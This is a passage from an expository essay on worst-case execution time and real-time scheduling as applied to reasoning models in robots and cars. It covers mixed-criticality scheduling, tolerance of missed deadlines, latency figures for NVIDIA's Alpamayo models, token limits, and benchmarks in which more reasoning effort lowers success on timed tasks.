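All these calculations take C as given. Audsley and colleagues treat it as known in advance "by some means", and finding those means has become its own research field. The proofs require a worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound on how long the program can run on given hardware, not just the longest run seen so far.

Static analysis derives the bound without running the program. A tool traces the paths through the compiled code and uses a model of the processor to calculate the time of the slowest path. It can give a bound only if the number of passes through each loop has a known limit.

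The processor is the harder part to model. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey of methods and tools by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, lists caches, pipelines and branch prediction among the features that make this difficult. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor. Whether a value is in the cache depends on what ran before, including any task that interrupted this one. When the tool cannot prove that a value is in the cache, it usually has to assume a slow read from main memory. If a cached read took 4 cycles and an uncached one 200, code that spends its time on reads that hit the cache, but that the tool cannot prove will do so, could get a bound fifty times its usual run time.

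Baruah and Guo (2013) point out in *Mixed Criticality Scheduling upon Varying Speed Processors* that manufacturers design ordinary commercial processors for good average performance, while the special-purpose processors in safety-critical systems are highly predictable. Yet designers increasingly use commercial processors in safety-critical systems too.

Graphics processors, which run most large models, are harder still to analyse. They run thousands of threads at once, and the hardware and its driver choose the order by rules that manufacturers often do not publish. Programs on the same chip compete for memory. A program that has started may also be hard to interrupt quickly, which brings back the blocking problem.

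Many engineers therefore measure how long their code takes to run. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, describes how teams at the aircraft-electronics maker Honeywell did this. They relied mainly on timed test runs. For more critical software, they studied the program's paths and wrote extra tests to force the slowest ones, and they sometimes emptied the cache whenever the processor switched tasks. They counted instruction cycles only in a few crucial places, such as the task-switching code.

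The teams then added a margin. In three aircraft systems, the time limits they set averaged 21%, 34% and 72% above the longest measured run, excluding a few outliers above 400% in the last two systems. Such margins are based on experience and do not prove anything about the longest possible run.

Statistics can make the choice of margin more principled. An analyst fits a distribution to the longest of many measured runs and estimates a time that a run should exceed with a probability of, say, one in a billion. This works only if the test runs resemble the runs in use. If a rare error-handling path never ran during testing, the measurements don't include the time it takes.

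A third approach enforces the bound while the program runs. Vestal asks how anyone can have a highly trusted time limit for software that may contain an infinite loop. Aircraft systems use time partitioning, in which the operating system stops a task when it has used up its time budget. Proofs that the other tasks will meet their deadlines can then use this budget as the task's C, whatever is wrong with its program. The same method could limit a reasoning model whose run time nobody can bound, but it protects only the other tasks, since the stopped task may have produced nothing.

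### When tasks differ in importance

Rate-monotonic scheduling assigns priorities by period, regardless of importance. In the robot, the safety check has the lowest priority because it runs least often. Suppose perception needs 21 milliseconds per run instead of 10. It finishes after 27 milliseconds and still meets its own deadline easily, but the safety check misses its deadline.

Aircraft engineers often meet this problem, because one processor may run software at several levels of criticality. Vestal cites the standard DO-178B, under which an error in level A software might cause the loss of the aircraft, while an error at level D might at worst be an inconvenience. Vestal conjectures that people set a larger worst-case execution time when they need to be surer that a task won't exceed it. Each task therefore gets several worst-case execution times, one per level of assurance. To check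 that a level D task will meet its deadline, the engineer uses the ordinary times for every task that can delay it, but checking a level A task requires the cautious times for all of them.

This frees processor time that a single set of cautious figures would reserve. Vestal measured the factor by which all execution times could grow before the proof failed. Compared with traditional analysis, that factor rose by 11%, 42% and 59% in the three aircraft systems. The two larger gains also required the scheduler to cut long critical tasks into short slices so that they could run at a higher priority. The teams had not collected their data for this purpose, so Vestal had to construct the second set of figures and calls the results suggestive but not conclusive. The data do not test the conjecture either. In the one system listed in detail, level A tasks have margins of 15% to 19%, while level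 D margins range from zero to 48%. The level A tests may simply have been thorough enough to need less padding.

In *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, Baruah, Burns and Davis extend Vestal's method by letting the scheduler drop tasks. In their example, three jobs arrive at time 0. Two are critical and due at 3.5, and a less critical one is due at 2. The designer believes that each job needs at most 1 unit of time, but the certification authority insists on allowing 1.5 for the critical ones. No fixed order satisfies both the designer and the authority if all three jobs always run.

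Their solution is to run a critical job first and check after 1 unit whether it has finished. If it has, the less critical job runs next and the other critical job last, and all three finish on time. If it hasn't, the scheduler discards the less critical job, and both critical jobs finish by time 3. This satisfies both the designer, who needs all three jobs on time if the designer's figures are right, and the authority, which needs the two critical jobs on time even if those figures are wrong.

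A similar rule applies to tasks that repeat. The processor starts in a normal mode. When any job uses up its normal budget without finishing, the system switches to a critical mode and stops all the less critical tasks. Baruah and colleagues compare this with a milder rule that stops a less critical task only when it exceeds its own budget. The stricter rule makes more sets of tasks provably safe, but one slow job can stop all the less critical tasks at once.

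Both rules have a problem in the robot example. If perception counts as less critical than the check, the scheduler can stop perception after 10 milliseconds, and the check will finish on time. But the check needs the image that perception was processing, so it will use stale data. Baruah and colleagues assume independent tasks, but a control loop is largely a chain of dependent ones.

Later work has looked for less drastic ways to cut back. *MC-ADAPT* criticizes schemes that penalize all the less critical tasks together or fix the penalties at design time. It instead chooses which task to drop while the system runs. Davis, Burns and Bate (2022), in *Compensating Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, keep the less critical tasks running in less precise versions that need less computing time, which would suit the robot better. The field is now large, and the final edition of Burns and Davis's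 review, *Mixed Criticality Systems* (2026), takes 114 pages to cover work up to the end of 2025.

### How many misses a controller survives

So far, every critical job has had to be on time, but many control loops can tolerate some missed deadlines, as suggested by the inverted pendulum that leaned only 1.6% further after one missed cycle. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan formalized this tolerance as the (m,k)-firm requirement, under which at least m of any k consecutive jobs must meet their deadlines. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí later defined a wider family of such rules, called weakly hard constraints. Some limit the misses in any window of jobs, and another limits how many misses can occur in a row.

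Papers use this notation inconsistently. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* that many later papers use m and K to mean at most m misses in K jobs. With m = 1 and K = 10, the original rule allows nine misses in ten jobs, while the later one allows only one.

Maggio and colleagues asked how many consecutive missed deadlines a controller can tolerate without any change to its design. The answer depends on what the system does after a miss. It can set the motor command to zero or hold the last value. It can also kill the late job, let it continue and skip the next one, or let it continue while the next one queues behind it.

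For each combination, they wrote down one matrix that describes how the machine's state changes over a cycle that meets its deadline, and another for a cycle that misses it. Any history of hits and misses is then represented by a product of these matrices. The system is stable if every permitted history shrinks errors in the long run. This is the case when the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any permitted sequence can produce, is below 1. No general procedure can decide whether it is, but software can usually compute close upper and lower bounds.

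They applied the method to an unstable test system, of the kind that could stand for a self-balancing scooter, and to a motor for electric car steering. The table gives the number of consecutive misses for which they could prove stability:

| Command after a miss | Late job | Unstable system, 10 ms period | Steering motor, 10 µs period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Killed | 1 | any number |
| Zero | Continues, next skipped | 1 | 17 |
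| Zero | Continues, next queued | 1 | 1 |
| Last value | Killed | 5 | 2 |
| Last value | Continues, next skipped | 2 | 1 |
| Last value | Continues, next queued | 0 | 0 |

The same motor with the same controller can tolerate any number of misses or none, depending on how misses are handled. The motor is stable when left alone, so a command of zero does little harm, while an old command keeps pushing it in a direction that may no longer be right. The unstable system goes out of control without a command, so an old command is often better than none. Queuing did worst or tied for worst in both systems, even though it loses no work.

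Seventeen misses at 10 microseconds each also last only 0.17 milliseconds in total. The figures come from a mathematical model with the real motor's parameters, so they don't account for effects that the model leaves out.

Killing late jobs looks best in the table but has practical drawbacks. A killed job may leave data half-updated, and Maggio and colleagues consider it risky to build a mechanism that undoes this cleanly. The next job also starts from nearly the same inputs, so it may be slow for the same reason. If every job needs 12 milliseconds and is killed after 10, none will finish.

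Stability is also a low standard. It means that errors eventually die out, but a car's steering could wander badly before they do. Cervin and Maggio make this point in follow-up work on bursts of misses, which examines performance during recovery as well as stability. Maggio and colleagues had postponed work on rules that limit misses within a window, because such limits do not translate directly into a set of matrices. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends the proofs to these rules by using an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks which sequences of hits and misses a rule still allows.

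### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of hard-deadline analysis mainly complain that it reserves processor time that is almost never used. A paper in the *WMC 2022 Proceedings* (2022), from a workshop on mixed criticality, notes that the classical proofs assume every job takes its worst-case time and so can leave the processor heavily underused on average. If the robot's check usually took 15 milliseconds but had a proven bound of 60, the designer would have to reserve the whole processor for a workload that usually needs 55% of it.

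Designing for the worst case costs manufacturers money. According to Maggio and colleagues, many aim for a processor load above 80%, which worst-case methods usually cannot support, especially on chips with several cores. These manufacturers therefore design for average run times plus a safety margin and accept that deadlines may occasionally be missed. Maggio and colleagues study consecutive misses because, they say, misses tend to come in bursts when the system is briefly overloaded.

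*Real-Time scheduling* adds that hard deadlines can make control worse. A controller that runs more often and is sometimes late may do better than one that runs slowly enough never to be late.

The usual argument for hard deadlines is that they let people divide the work. As *Real-Time scheduling* explains, once control engineers express their needs as periods and deadlines, someone else can verify the timing without knowing anything about the machine. Maggio and colleagues' table shows that without this division, the person checking the schedule needs a model of the motor, the controller's design and the rule for handling late jobs to decide whether two missed deadlines in a row are acceptable.

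In time-partitioned aircraft systems, Vestal notes, other tasks can use the reserved time left over when a task finishes early. The robot could likewise use its spare 45% for work without a hard deadline, such as improving its map. But the designer cannot promise that time to a second critical task, and mixed-criticality scheduling exists largely to relax that restriction.

The objection is therefore strong where a miss does little harm or the machine can tolerate it, and weak where a single late job can cause an accident. It also applies only to bounds that are too high. Liu and Layland thought constant run times and strictly periodic requests were their least defensible assumptions, but they considered the benefits large enough to recommend both as design goals for any task that needs a guarantee. Weakly hard methods also need a bound on run time, because proving that a controller never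 misses more than two deadlines in a row requires knowing how long a late job can take.

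## How long a reasoning model can take

All of these proofs, including the weakly hard ones, start from a limit on how long a job can run. For a reasoning model, that limit would be a sum like this:

worst-case time = longest wait to start + prefill time of the longest input + token limit × slowest time per token

A robot also needs time to prepare its camera images and to turn the answer into movements. Engineers could in principle estimate each part of the total time, but in practice they don't know some of the values, and cautious guesses give a total far above the time the model usually takes.

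### What varies from one answer to the next

The number of tokens usually matters most. *TimelyLLM* (2024), which presents a system for serving language models to robots, measured single requests and found that decode took over 99% of the time. A model stops decoding when it generates an end marker or reaches a limit that its operator has set. Without a limit, nobody can bound the run time. With a limit, a language model is in one respect easier to analyse than many ordinary programs, because it usually carries out nearly the same operations for every token, whatever the text is about. (The work per token grows slowly as the text gets longer, since the model has more of it to look back on.)

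Prefill time depends on the length of the input. A car with a fixed set of cameras gives its model the same number of images each time, so its prefill time hardly varies. A software agent that reads an error log might get two hundred words or fifty thousand.

Other jobs on the same chip can lengthen both the wait to start and the time per token. Generating several answers in parallel and keeping the best also adds delay, because the batch finishes only when its longest answer does (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). If one answer in a hundred is very long, a batch of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing one.

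Long answers delay other requests too. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, model a server as a queue and find that capping the output of a very small fraction of requests can greatly reduce the waiting time. The standard formula for a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, shows why:

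average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of requests per second, S is the time one request takes, E[S²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Squaring S gives rare long answers a large weight. Suppose a request arrives every 5 seconds on average, 99% of requests take 2 seconds, and 1% take 60 seconds. The average wait is then 8.3 seconds. If the operator cuts the long answers off after 10 seconds, the average wait falls to 0.85 seconds, even though the other 99% of requests take as long as before.

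A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which slows the model down. A ten-minute test in a cool laboratory may not reveal this slowdown, which may last all afternoon on a robot working outdoors in summer. If the model runs on a remote computer, the network adds a delay that also varies.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models

Reported times for similar models can differ widely, as they do for NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which are VLAs for cars. Each model takes camera images and the car's recent movements, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and produces a path for about the next six seconds.

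NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a latency of 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, and gives 100 milliseconds as the typical requirement for driving. Image processing and prefill take 20 milliseconds, 40 tokens of reasoning take 70, and generating the path takes 9. At 1.75 milliseconds per token, a 41st token would push the latency past 100 milliseconds. Without reasoning, the total is 29 milliseconds, but reasoning seems to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the drivable area in 11% of cases with reasoning and 17% without it.

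NVIDIA has since renamed this model Alpamayo 1. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, timed the public version on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop computer for AI work. Generating one path took an average of about 4 seconds over 100 runs on a single scene. The model decoded 10.12 tokens per second, or one every 99 milliseconds, which is more than fifty times slower than NVIDIA's figure. The workstation card can read its memory six or seven times as fast as the Spark, so the hardware probably explains only part of the gap. NVIDIA's paper covers versions with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and its timing table does not give the size, so the model it timed may also have been smaller than the public one.

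In practice, the model wrote between 11 and 20 tokens, which took between 1.1 and 2 seconds. Its default limit is 256 tokens, which would take about 25 seconds. With the other steps included, a run that reached the limit would last 27 or 28 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 metres per second to cover more than half a kilometre.

Jeon and colleagues note that a lower token limit would guarantee a shorter decode time. They kept the default because a tighter limit might damage the model's reasoning and they had never seen the model write more than 20 tokens. They leave the question outside their study. In a worst-case estimate, however, allowing 256 tokens instead of 20 makes the decode time almost 13 times as long.

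The length of the model's path suggests a limit on its reasoning. Each path covers 6.4 seconds from the latest observation, so after 4 seconds of computation only the last 2.4 seconds are still in the future, and after 6.4 seconds none are. On the Spark, the model would reach that point at roughly 40 tokens. A limit of 40 tokens would therefore lose no usable path in this set-up, because any path that needed more reasoning would expire before it arrived.

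Much of the time Jeon and colleagues saved came from removing repeated work. A driving system often generates several possible paths, and Alpamayo 1 writes a separate explanation for each. Six paths took 13.33 seconds. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 4.10 seconds by having the model write one explanation for all six paths and by speeding up the path generator. Sharing the explanation helped mainly because the original program processed the same camera images six times. Image processing took 5.6 times as long for six paths as for one, while decoding took only 1.3 times as long.

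The shortcut made little difference to performance in the tests. With it, the closest of the six paths was on average 0.743 metres from the path the car took, compared with 0.725 metres without it. In simulation, the car drove an average of 137 metres before its first failure with the shortcut, compared with 132 without it.

The path generator was also easier to speed up than the reasoning, because it always runs the same ten steps. Jeon and colleagues could reserve its memory in advance, record the commands for one step and replay them, which cut the average step from 63 to 47 milliseconds. A fixed number of identical steps also lets an engineer derive a time bound. The reasoning varies in length, and neither change affects its 256-token limit.

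Alpamayo could still be useful in cars despite these 4 seconds. Jeon and colleagues point out that developers often run such models beside lighter ones that can react sooner. NVIDIA describes the earlier Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres, which developers use to derive compact models for the car.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a compact model released in November 2026 that has 2 billion weights and writes out its reasoning only when a scene requires it. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer built for vehicles. At 20 metres per second, a car covers less than 4 metres in that time, compared with 80 metres in 4 seconds.

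This is a large improvement, but a designer could not use 190 milliseconds as a worst-case execution time. The figure comes from the post's AI-generated summary, which does not specify the number of runs or whether the figure is an average or a bound. That difference matters more for this model than for one that always reasons. If the model skips reasoning on an empty road and reasons at a confusing junction, its slowest runs will come when the car most needs an answer, and measurements from mostly routine driving would include few of them. Reasoning more than tripled the total time in the Alpamayo-R1 timings.

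The speed of Alpamayo 2 Edge also depends partly on the text it generates. It includes a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. This saves time when the guesses are right, but the main model has to replace wrong ones, so an unusual explanation may take longer than a routine one of the same length.

| Model | Hardware | Reported time | What the figure is |
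|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 99 ms | Total with 40 reasoning tokens |
| Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | about 4 s | Average of 100 runs on one scene |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | DRIVE AGX Thor | 160–190 ms | Range, with no stated basis |

### Why the longest run so far is not a bound

Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, tried to measure the worst-case response time of a language model that coaches a simulated student driver. The model receives the car's speed, position and steering, along with the direction of the driver's head, and decides whether to do nothing, give a one-sentence instruction or operate the car itself. They used versions of Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights.

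Prahlad and colleagues tested the models under unusually favourable conditions, with short prompts, answers capped at 30 tokens, and a powerful workstation instead of a shared server. They timed each model 300 times and used its longest run as its deadline, which was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. When they ran the whole system, the models missed some of these deadlines.

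Prahlad and colleagues name three main causes. The rest of the program interfered with the model, the system called the model every 100 milliseconds, and the model took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing. The timed runs evidently did not reproduce all these conditions. The call rate alone rules out a guarantee of the kind Liu and Layland proved. If calls ran one at a time and each took as long as the slowest test run, even the smallest model would need 186% of its processor's time.

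Some misses would be likely even if the tests had matched real conditions perfectly. Suppose all runs are independent and follow the same distribution. After 300 tests, the chance that the next run is longer than all of them is 1 in 301. At ten calls per second, that is about one miss every 30 seconds.

In one simulated task, the vehicle had to stop at a sign 100 metres ahead from a speed of 10 metres per second. With constant braking this takes 20 seconds, or 200 runs of the model. Together with the 300 test runs, that makes 500, and each is equally likely to be the longest. So there is a 40% chance that the longest run comes during the drive and misses the deadline. Prahlad and colleagues would have needed about 36 million test runs to bring the expected rate down to one miss in 1,000 hours by testing alone.

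Prahlad and colleagues describe the missed deadlines as relatively rare, which is fair given how often the system called the model. Their system also had hard-coded rules to fall back on. But they based the deadlines on the models' speed rather than on how soon the car needed an answer, so a model that always met its 613-millisecond deadline could still be too slow to respond to a child stepping into the road.

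A safety margin helps only if it covers the unusual runs. In the aircraft systems that Vestal described, the largest average margin was 72% above the longest measured run. Adding the same margin to the 20 tokens that Jeon and colleagues observed would allow about 34. That might be enough for years, but the model could still produce a 35th token, because the limit is 256.

### Limits on tokens and time

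A system can reliably bound the length of an answer only by enforcing a limit. A token limit stops the model after a set number of tokens, but it does not bound the time on its own, because a hot or busy chip can take longer to generate the same number. A time-out stops the model at a set time even when the chip is slow, but it needs a little slack because work already sent to the chip may have to finish first.

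Hostile inputs can also lengthen a model's reasoning, as Han, Wu and Chen (2026) show in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*. Token limits and time-outs are useful defences because they work whatever causes the extra text.

As with time partitioning, stopping the model in this way does not guarantee an answer. With a limit of 15 tokens, Alpamayo 1 could never decode for much more than 1.5 seconds on the Spark, but it would run out of tokens on some of the scenes that Jeon and colleagues tested. With a limit of 256, it would probably always finish, but its worst-case time would be too long for most driving decisions. A designer therefore has to use statistics, rather than proof, to estimate how often the model finishes within a limit short enough for the machine.

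### Guarantees on a shared server

Limiting a request's tokens does not shorten its wait behind other requests. *TimelyLLM* reports that most batching systems serve requests in order of arrival, regardless of urgency, so a robot's question about an obstacle could wait behind a request for a holiday itinerary.

Many servers use learned programs to decide which requests to accept, and these programs can be wrong. *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) proposes a guard that protects urgent requests from these errors. It reserves a fixed number of places in each time window for an assured class of requests and starts those requests before the others. The learned program can make proposals about the remaining places but can't take the reserved ones.

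The guard is guaranteed to admit assured requests up to the reserved number, however badly the learned program behaves, provided that everyone agrees when each window starts. The admitted requests are guaranteed to finish on time only if the server has enough capacity, the queue of assured requests stays short, and no request takes longer than an assumed maximum.

Tsai tested the guard on two older graphics cards, with answers of about 16 tokens and a deadline of 1.82 seconds. In 40 runs, none of the 2,880 assured requests was late. Without the guard, between 86% and 94% were late. The guarantee failed in two settings, as expected from its conditions. When Tsai raised the reservation to 19% above the server's capacity, 69% of the assured requests were late. Many requests also missed a deadline of 350 milliseconds, which is shorter than a request takes even without waiting.

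Tsai cautions that the perfect score comes from ten runs per setting, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% per run at the 95% confidence level. A complete worst-case theorem remains future work. Even with such a theorem, the designer would have to supply the longest time a request can take, much as response-time analysis takes C as given. The guard also cannot interrupt a request once it has started, so a long answer to an ordinary user's request could block an urgent one. An output cap limits that blocking, and Tsai does not let the learned program change the cap.

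### Sharing a chip with deadline tasks

On a robot, the model may share its chip with programs that have their own deadlines. EdgePace, the scheduler by Mei and colleagues, pauses a language model when the cameras need the memory. A model computes each token by passing data through a stack of layers. When Mei and colleagues paused a small model only between layers, the wait for the next stopping point averaged 44 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds that each camera image allows. Pausing at safe points inside the layers as well reduced the average wait to 2.3 milliseconds but made the model about 4% slower.

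At each point, the scheduler estimates how much time the camera jobs and the model have left, and checks how heavily the camera programs are using memory. If the risk to the camera jobs is high, it pauses the model and checks again every millisecond. If the model's answer is about to become stale, the scheduler lets the model continue despite the risk, so neither the camera jobs nor the model is guaranteed to finish in time.

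Across four devices and two tasks, EdgePace reduced missed deadlines by 24.1% to 96.1% compared with running the model unmanaged, but 7.5% of sensor jobs were still late in the worst robot-tracking test. Mei and colleagues state that their time estimates are the longest run times they observed, not worst-case bounds. The models in these tests wrote at most 16 tokens per answer, so the finding that every answer arrived while it was still fresh may not extend to models that write hundreds of tokens before answering.

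### Running the model somewhere else

A robot can avoid some of these conflicts by sending its camera images to a larger computer. The Microsoft Research blog post *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving the models off the robot can improve both task success and efficiency. Weight and power are part of the reason. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a Microsoft study of robots that move around and handle objects, found that smaller onboard graphics chips could not run the full set of programs, and larger ones drained the battery several hours sooner.

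The same study found that the added network delay made the robots less accurate at their tasks, and that sending everything to a distant data centre required too much bandwidth to be practical. This is compatible with the blog post, because a robot can gain more from a better or faster model than it loses by using the network, depending on the task and the distance to the computer.

The Next Web breaks the delay into steps. A robot that computes on board has to capture an image and run the model. With a remote computer, it also has to compress the image, send it, wait for the reply and unpack it. On a fast wired link, the round trip can take about 30 milliseconds, which is most of the cycle of a movement controller running at 30 Hz but very short compared with a long chain of thought. If a remote chip decoded ten times as fast as the DGX Spark, 20 tokens would take 0.2 seconds instead of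 2, saving about 1.8 seconds of decoding while adding 30 milliseconds for the round trip.

Variation in the delay is harder to handle than the average and, according to The Next Web, more important. A mobile robot usually depends on a wireless link, which can lose data and have to resend it, or fail completely when the robot enters a lift. No scheduler on the server can limit the delays this causes. A designer can prove that a remote model will meet a deadline only by assuming that the link works, so a robot that must stay safe without the link needs an onboard system that can act alone.

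### Will faster chips solve the problem?

The most obvious objection is that the hardware will catch up, and the Alpamayo figures support it. In May 2026, a model from this family took about 4 seconds on a desktop computer, and by November a smaller successor took less than 0.2 seconds on a computer made for cars. NVIDIA's *Build Next-Gen Physical AI with Edge‑First LLMs for Autonomous Vehicles and Robotics*, a post about its software for running models on vehicles and robots, argues that the challenge is now to fit good reasoning within strict limits on power and latency, rather than to run a language model at all.

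The objection may well be right for short answers with a firm token limit. At the decoding speed in *Alpamayo-R1*, 256 tokens of reasoning would take 0.45 seconds, and the whole run less than half a second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has 1.25 seconds to decide about an obstacle 50 metres away. An engineer who could show that the chip never dropped below half that decoding speed would have a usable bound on the run time, even when the model used every token allowed.

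A chain of thought of 2,000 tokens would still take 3.5 seconds at that speed. On faster chips, generating 256 tokens still takes almost thirteen times as long as generating 20. Faster chips can bring the longer time within the deadline, but whether they do depends on the machine as much as on the model.

Running a model faster can delay other programs on the same computer. On one computer that Mei and colleagues tested, an optimized program ran the model more than five times as fast as the ordinary one, but the share of late sensor jobs rose from 23% to about 35% because the model and the sensor jobs needed the same memory.

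Smaller models are faster but may not be good enough. In the driving-coach experiment, the 1-billion-weight model responded fastest but failed to stop the car at the sign. Prahlad and colleagues call its accuracy dangerously low. The largest model was the slowest but gave the best guidance, with fewer interventions. This is weak evidence against small models in general, because the models tested were general-purpose, while NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Edge specifically to drive. The experiment does show that designers have to test speed and judgement together.

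Developers may also use a faster chip to run a larger model that does more reasoning in the same time, instead of reducing latency. In NVIDIA's tests, a version of the driving model with 7 billion weights predicted the car's path with 11% less error than one with 0.5 billion.

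## When longer reasoning makes the outcome worse

Developers could make reasoning models faster by having them reason less, but reasoning improves their answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and reported that its accuracy on competition mathematics rose the longer it reasoned. Other companies soon released similar models, and many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason.

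Those gains came from tests in which the environment is paused while the model reasons. Several groups have now measured what happens to the gains when the environment keeps changing during that time.

### An effort setting that works in reverse

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The simulated clock keeps running and new messages can arrive while the model generates text. Some tasks test whether a model can carry out a long series of changes or find information, and others depend on timing. In one timed task, the model has to ask several colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

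They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at three effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Long series of changes | Finding information | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 26.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% |

More reasoning effort raised scores on the first two kinds of task but lowered them on the timed tasks, and the high-effort version failed every timed task. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model spent generating text, that version completed 34.4% of the timed tasks, so it had failed those because it was too slow.

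Reasoning does not always make a model slower overall. On the timed tasks, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% with reasoning and 8.1% without. Froger and colleagues note that the reasoning version writes more tokens per step but needs fewer steps, which can make up for the delay. Qwen3 did worse with reasoning, falling from 1.2% to zero. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Some timed tasks require several actions at almost the same moment, which the test software could not issue, so even an instant model would have failed some of them.

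### The same task with the clock stopped

A model may score low on a timed task because it is too slow or because the task is hard. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running the same tasks on different clocks. Thirty of its 50 tasks take place on imitation websites, where a model might have to win a live auction without bidding over $3,600, and the other 20 are games. The model receives a screenshot for every second of simulated time. On the real clock, the auction or game continues while the model and its server produce an answer, whereas on the paused clock it stops until the answer arrives.

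Of the 12 models tested on the real clock, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44% of the tasks in its best run. It completed only 36% in all three of its runs, which is the more relevant figure for an agent that gets one attempt. Six of the models also ran on the paused clock. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, but on the real clock Opus 5 completed only 14% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24%.

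*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) slowed the game clock as well as stopping it. Its 100 small visual games, built by coding agents, include one in which the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high effort setting, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of the speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth and 75% with the game paused.

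At a sixty-fourth of normal speed, ten seconds of reasoning take only 0.16 seconds of game time, yet Astra still scored 18 points below its paused result. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything is moving. Their tests of a weaker model support this, since it did better with the clock paused even on versions of the games that had changing scenes but did not require a quick reaction. Part of what looks like slowness may therefore be difficulty in understanding movement.

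Pausing a game while models decide can also change which model scores higher. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per decision, with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text and took about half a second. The models played six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, from written descriptions of the screen. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, a model's previous command stayed in force while it decided, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 for progress, compared with 13.51 for Jev.

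Jev was also often too slow. In one game of Snake, it decided to turn left, which was safe in the position it had seen. But the decision took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the snake had already gone one square further down, where turning left led it into a deadly square.

Bird, where the player flaps to fly through gaps between pipes, was the only game in which Jev did no worse with the clock running. In this game, the model plans a series of flaps in advance, much as a robot's movement model produces an action chunk. Pan and colleagues think this may explain the result, but they did not test it separately.

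### Does more effort help or hurt?

With the clock paused, higher effort improved the results of all six models that Tang and colleagues tested that way. Claude Opus 5, for example, rose from 62% to 70%. On the real clock, the results were mixed. The table shows averages over three runs for the nine models with an adjustable effort setting:

| Model | Time per decision, low → high effort | Success, low → high effort |
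|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 → 4.0 s | 42.0% → 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.7 → 3.4 s | 27.3% → 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 → 5.7 s | 18.0% → 10.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.5 → 6.5 s | 16.0% → 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7 → 5.2 s | 15.3% → 12.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.6 → 2.2 s | 15.3% → 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0 → 7.2 s | 13.3% → 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 3.3 → 4.3 s | 13.3% → 10.7% |
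| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.4 → 3.5 s | 8.7% → 10.0% |

Six models did worse with more reasoning effort. Three did better, but only by one or two successes in 150 attempts, which could easily be chance. The largest declines are harder to attribute to chance, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 27 successes to 16 and Kimi K3 from 20 to 10.

Single runs can mislead here. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 16% to 8%, a slightly larger relative decline than its average. Tang and colleagues also cite Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as improving with effort, from 6% to 8%, but over three runs it got worse.

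Aggarwal and Welleck found that extra reasoning effort made almost no difference at full speed. Astra passed 8% of their games at low effort and 9% at very high effort. The gap between the two settings grew to 15 points at a sixty-fourth of the speed and 17 points with the clock paused. At full speed, the delay cancelled the benefit of the extra reasoning.

A simple formula explains why the effect can go either way. It comes from Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, who studied applications that keep using a model's last answer until a new one arrives. One of their simulated tasks is a support call in which the recorder has to pause while the customer reads out card details. If the right decision comes three seconds late, the recording includes three seconds of card number. They therefore measure the share of time during which the decision in use is correct. For a model that is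 always right but always late by the same amount, this is

share of time correct = 1 − K × L / H

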